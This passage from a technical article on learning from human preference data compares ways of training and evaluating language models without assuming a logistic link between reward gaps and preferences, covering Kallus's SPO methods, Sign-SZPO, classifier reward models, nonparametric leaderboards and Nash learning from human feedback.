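Cubing the gaps, for example, breaks this rule. Two gaps of 1 add up to a gap of 2, whose cube is 8, but the cubes of the two smaller gaps add up to only 2. The only increasing functions that satisfy the rule over a whole range of gaps are those that multiply every gap by the same positive constant. The two sets can therefore differ only in scale and in the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

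The result depends on several assumptions:

- One unknown curve serves every pair and every prompt.
- The reward gaps are varied enough. For any gap that occurs and any small extra amount, some prompt must have three answers whose gaps match those two sizes.
- Raters compare the kinds of pairs that the reference policy produces, as they will if the developer samples both answers from it.

The first assumption is the most demanding. Suppose raters are consistent about maths and erratic about poetry, so that a 75% preference means a reward gap of 1 on a maths prompt and 3 on a poetry prompt. A method that estimates one curve will treat the two gaps as equal. Estimating the curve also doesn't help with the joke that divides raters or the nearly identical essay drafts, because no increasing curve fits those cases.

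### Why the missing scale does no harm

If the scale of the rewards is unknown, fixing the weight β of a KL penalty doesn't fix how strong the penalty is relative to the rewards. Kallus therefore maximizes the policy's average reward while keeping its average KL divergence from the reference policy within a limit κ. Doubling all the rewards doubles the β that meets this limit, so the policy doesn't change.

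A KL budget also limits the damage from a slightly wrong curve. In the previous section, raters followed the Gaussian link, and with β = 1 the policy's odds of A against B were 28 to 1 under the rescaled Gaussian rewards and 43 to 1 under the logistic fit to two pairs. The first policy has a KL divergence of 0.91, and if the second must stay within that budget, its odds drop to 29 to 1. Most of the difference therefore came from the scale of the rewards, and little from the ratio between the gaps. A developer who sets a KL budget has less reason to worry about choosing between the logistic and Gaussian links. Estimating the curve is mainly useful when raters follow a curve quite different from both.

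### Three ways to fit a policy with an unknown curve

DPO predicts that raters choose A over B with probability σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function and h is the policy's log-odds of A against B minus the reference policy's. Kallus keeps h but replaces the logistic function with an unknown function Ψ(h), which also absorbs β. Kallus's three methods all train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

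**Profiled SPO** fits a rising curve alongside the policy.

1. Calculate h for every training pair under the current policy, and sort the pairs by h.
2. Find the non-decreasing curve that makes the labels most probable. Suppose the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the first answer won. The second and third are out of order, so the best curve gives both 50%, and the five fitted values are 0, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.
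3. Hold this curve fixed and take several gradient steps to improve the policy.
4. Refit the curve and repeat.

Kallus proves that the policy converges to the best one but does not prove how fast. The fitted curve is a step function, which is awkward for training because the gradient is zero on each flat step.

**Orthogonalized SPO** replaces the staircase with a smooth regression.

1. Calculate h for the training pairs.
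2. For each pair, estimate the chance that the first answer wins from the results of *other* pairs with similar values of h, giving the closest ones the most weight.
3. Use these estimates in the usual log loss, take gradient steps and repeat.
4. At the end, check whether h is positively correlated with the labels. The regression curve is free to fall as well as rise, so a policy that ranks every answer backwards can achieve the same loss. If the correlation is negative, reverse the sign of h.

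The name refers to a property of the loss that makes the policy insensitive to small errors in the curve. These errors enter the bound on the policy's error only as products of two small terms. If the curve is smooth enough, the bound shrinks as fast as if the developer already knew the curve.

**Ranking SPO** doesn't estimate a curve at all. It compares pairs with other pairs. If the curve rises, a pair in which the first answer won should usually have a higher h than a pair in which the first answer lost. The method looks for the policy that puts as many of these pairs of pairs as possible in the right order. A count has no useful gradient, so in practice Kallus minimizes a smooth substitute,

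$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i + s_j)}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the value of h for pair i with the preferred answer first. DPO has the same loss with $s_i$ alone. Suppose a policy favours the right answer by 3 in one pair and the wrong answer by 1 in another. The sum is positive, so this pair of pairs counts as correctly ordered. If the first margin were only 0.5, it would count as an error. The size of the margins therefore matters, whereas counting correct choices within pairs would use only their signs.

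Ranking needs more data in theory. For one class of complex policies, Kallus's bound on the error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for the orthogonalized method and $n^{-1/12}$ for ranking, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the orthogonalized method and 4,096 times as much for ranking. The bound for ranking applies to the exact count, whereas the smooth substitute brings the logistic curve back into the training.

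All these guarantees assume that the policy network can represent the best policy exactly. If it can't, the three methods may converge to different policies, possibly none of which is the closest the network can get to the best one.

### How the three methods compare with DPO

Kallus tested the methods on simulated labels. To create a curve that departs from the logistic one by an adjustable amount s, the simulation averages two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. In the first experiment, the preference probability at a reward gap d is

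$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(4(d - s)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(4(d + s))$$

At s = 0 this is an ordinary logistic curve. At s = 1.5 it is nearly flat in the middle.

| True gap | Preference at s = 0 | Preference at s = 1.5 | Log-odds at s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 98% | 56% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% | 2.76 |

At s = 1.5, doubling the gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the log-odds by more than 11, so a logistic fit badly distorts the spacing. Real data could follow this same curve if raters give whichever answer comes first a bonus of 1.5, and the developer randomizes the order without recording it.

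The first experiment used artificial prompts, each a list of 20 random numbers, with ten possible answers. A randomly chosen neural network set the true rewards. Each method learned from 1,000 preference pairs, and Kallus repeated the experiment 1,000 times, measuring the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2. All the methods did well with logistic labels. DPO got worse as s increased. Ranking SPO held steady for small departures from the logistic curve but declined for larger ones, which Kallus attributes to its logistic substitute. Profiled SPO had a lower average reward than the others at small s but stayed roughly level as s increased. Orthogonalized SPO did best at every value of s, including 0, where DPO assumes the right curve, so something other than robustness may explain part of its lead.

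In the second experiment, Kallus trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model generated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model scored them, and Kallus drew the preference labels from a shifted curve of the same kind. DPO again matched the other methods on logistic labels and fell behind as the curve departed from the logistic. But this time ranking SPO was the most stable of the three new methods. The other two gave noisy results, even though Kallus had mixed 5% of a logistic curve into both to steady the training.

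Kallus advises readers to treat the language-model results as qualitative. That experiment had only four repetitions, and each evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set that supplied the training data. Training was also short, with 100 batches of four comparisons. In both experiments one curve generated every label, so the main assumption was true by construction. The results show that these methods can work with the wrong curve, but not how they would perform with human raters whose noise varies from prompt to prompt.

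### Using only the winner

A developer can assume even less and use only which side won. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) applies this idea to training by trial and error, in rounds of four steps.

1. Change all the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Let the old and new policies perform the task, and ask the rater to compare the results.
3. Repeat the comparison several times and take a majority vote.
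4. If the new policy wins, move the parameters in that direction. If it loses, move them in the opposite direction.

Near the current parameters, the average reward is almost linear in any direction, so the winner of a comparison indicates which direction increases it. The curve must be smooth, increasing and symmetric between the two options, but its exact shape doesn't matter.

However, a majority vote can favour the worse policy. Suppose one policy scores 10 points 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always scores 3. The first has the higher average, 4 points against 3, but loses 60% of direct comparisons. Zhang and Ying address this in their theory by having raters compare batches of attempts by average reward, though they acknowledge that people may be poor at judging the average of a large batch.

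In experiments with two simulated robots, each update used a single comparison of one attempt by each policy. The labels came from either a logistic curve or a straight line. The table gives the final average score over 50 runs. ZPG is Zhang and Ying's earlier method, which assumes the logistic curve. The evolution strategy keeps whichever random variation the rater prefers.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
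|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then training | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the labels changed from logistic to linear, ZPG lost 388 and 248 points on the two robots, while Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 on each. Zhang and Ying attribute the difference to ZPG assuming the wrong curve. That is probably part of the explanation, but the evolution strategy assumes no curve and still lost 415 points on Hopper, so the linear labels may also have been harder to learn from.

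This robustness requires new comparisons of the current policy in every round, so a developer can't apply the method to an existing preference dataset. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which would be a serious problem for a language model if the bound is close to tight. Zhang and Ying tested only small networks with two layers of 64 units.

### Rewards from an ordinary classifier

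Sun and colleagues also do not try to recover the size of the reward differences, but they keep the reward model. They argue that a reward model only needs *order consistency*, which means ranking answers in the same order as the true reward. That is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not for training with a KL penalty.

One alternative to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model treats the two answers in each pair as separate training examples. The developer labels each answer "chosen" or "rejected", trains any standard classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the answer, and uses the predicted log-odds of "chosen" as the reward. Because the classifier isn't given the pairings, its score reflects how often similar answers were chosen over whatever they happened to be compared with. If raters compare good answers mostly with other good ones, and mediocre answers mostly with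 bad ones, the mediocre answers can get higher scores. Pairing answers at random reduces this problem.

To compare the two approaches, Sun and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 12,000 training runs. The design combined:

- six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without extra fine-tuning)
- two sets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness
- three ways of sampling the answers
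- six levels of label noise, with 5% to 38% of labels wrong
- four amounts of data, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons
- three reward models: a Bradley-Terry-Luce network, a classifier network and a classifier built from decision trees
- five random seeds.

Existing reward models supplied the "true" rewards and the simulated labels. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers, and the researchers measured the true reward of its picks. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry-Luce network, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as the labels got noisier.

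The simulated raters followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry-Luce model had the right link but still usually lost to the classifiers. This suggests that, for picking the best answer, having the right curve may matter less than how well a method handles noisy labels. It doesn't show that classifiers are robust to a wrong curve. The theory behind order consistency doesn't explain the result, because its main guarantee requires the ranking to agree with more than 85% of the labels, which no ranking can do when 38% of them are wrong.

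The same runs tested the recommendation to compare answers to different prompts. These comparisons improved the reward models, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt.

### Leaderboards without a fixed curve

For a leaderboard, the analyst can drop the curve by defining the score directly in terms of preference probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method for this. The analyst first chooses what the score should mean, and the paper gives three main options. The table applies each option to the three-answer data, treating A, B and C as language models.

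| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate (Borda) | 80% | 52.5% | 17.5% |
| Rank centrality | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Closest logistic rewards | 0.94 | 0.10 | −1.04 |

*Rank centrality* is based on a hypothetical rater who keeps switching from the current model to another, favouring models that tend to beat it. Each model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it. The last row gives the rewards whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds. These are the Bradley-Terry-Luce scores if that model is right, and they remain well defined if it's wrong. All three methods put the models in the same order here but space them differently. Rank centrality puts B much closer to A than to C, while the other two put it only slightly closer to A.

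The second step is to estimate the preference probabilities for each prompt, using any machine-learning model or an AI judge. Averaging the resulting scores over all the prompts would carry over any errors in these estimates, so Frauen and colleagues add a correction based on human labels. For a simple win rate, a standard correction of this kind works as follows. Suppose an AI judge predicts that A beats B 70% of the time over 10,000 prompts. Humans label a random 500 of these and choose A 66% of the time, while the judge predicts 72% for the same 500. The judge overestimates A's win rate by 6 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 64%. Using the human labels alone would give 66%, missing that the 500 prompts happened to suit A slightly more than the full set did.

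Frauen and colleagues build confidence intervals that remain valid when a flexible model supplies the predictions, and they work out which comparisons to label when the budget is limited. The method requires every pair of models to have some chance of being labelled on every kind of prompt. Given the prompt, whether a pair is labelled must also not depend on the preference. This condition fails if, for example, users vote only when one answer annoys them.

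Without a fixed curve, the analyst doesn't have to assume that the logistic model is true, but must now defend a choice of score.

### Training without a score

The most radical option is to give up on a single score for each answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and a rater picks the better answer. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists, even if preferences are circular.

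Suppose answer A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 80% and C beats A 60%. Each answer loses to one of the others more often than it wins. The unbeatable policy gives A 46% of the time, B 15% and C 38%, because every answer wins half its comparisons against this mixture.

If one answer beats all the others, the policy always gives that answer, however narrow its victories. In the earlier example where A narrowly beats both rivals but B has the higher average win rate, the policy always gives A. In the example with a 70% majority and a strongly opposed 30% minority, it also favours the majority's answer. Dropping the score therefore doesn't protect people with strong preferences. In practice, developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy from giving only one answer.

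Training requires a preference model that takes two answers and predicts which one will win. The policy learns to produce answers that beat an opponent's, where the opponent is usually some version of the policy itself. This is more demanding in several ways than using rewards.

- Data: without additivity, results for A against B and B against C place no firm limit on A against C, so the model needs evidence about many more pairs.
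- Computing: a reward model needs 16 evaluations to pick the best of 16 answers. Comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the model reads each pair in both orders.
- Stability: with circular preferences, a policy that simply learns to beat its latest version can go from A to C to B and back again. The algorithm has to damp these swings.
- Interpretation: an answer no longer has a score of its own, so a developer can't track its quality over time or set a minimum standard without naming an opponent.

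These costs are worth paying only if circular preferences are common enough to matter, and the evidence for that is mixed.

### When to free the curve

Estimating the curve is a more modest step. It works with ordinary preference data, even when each pair has only one label, because it pools all the pairs. But it makes rewards harder to interpret. The developer has to use the estimated curve to convert a reward gap into a preference probability, and a second training run may put rewards on a different scale.

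Checking whether a free curve is likely to help takes fairly little work. After ordinary DPO training, the developer calculates h for held-out pairs and plots how often the first answer wins at each value of h. If the points follow a logistic curve, apart from a change of scale, the developer has little reason to switch to a free curve. If the plotted curve is flat in the middle or levels off well below 100%, the developer should first check for position bias or random clicks.

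If neither explains the shape, Kallus suggests, as a compromise, fitting an initial policy, estimating the curve once from its values of h, and then training again with that curve held fixed. The second stage is as simple as DPO with a different link. But the curve can only be as good as the initial policy, and Kallus leaves the proof that the procedure works to future research.
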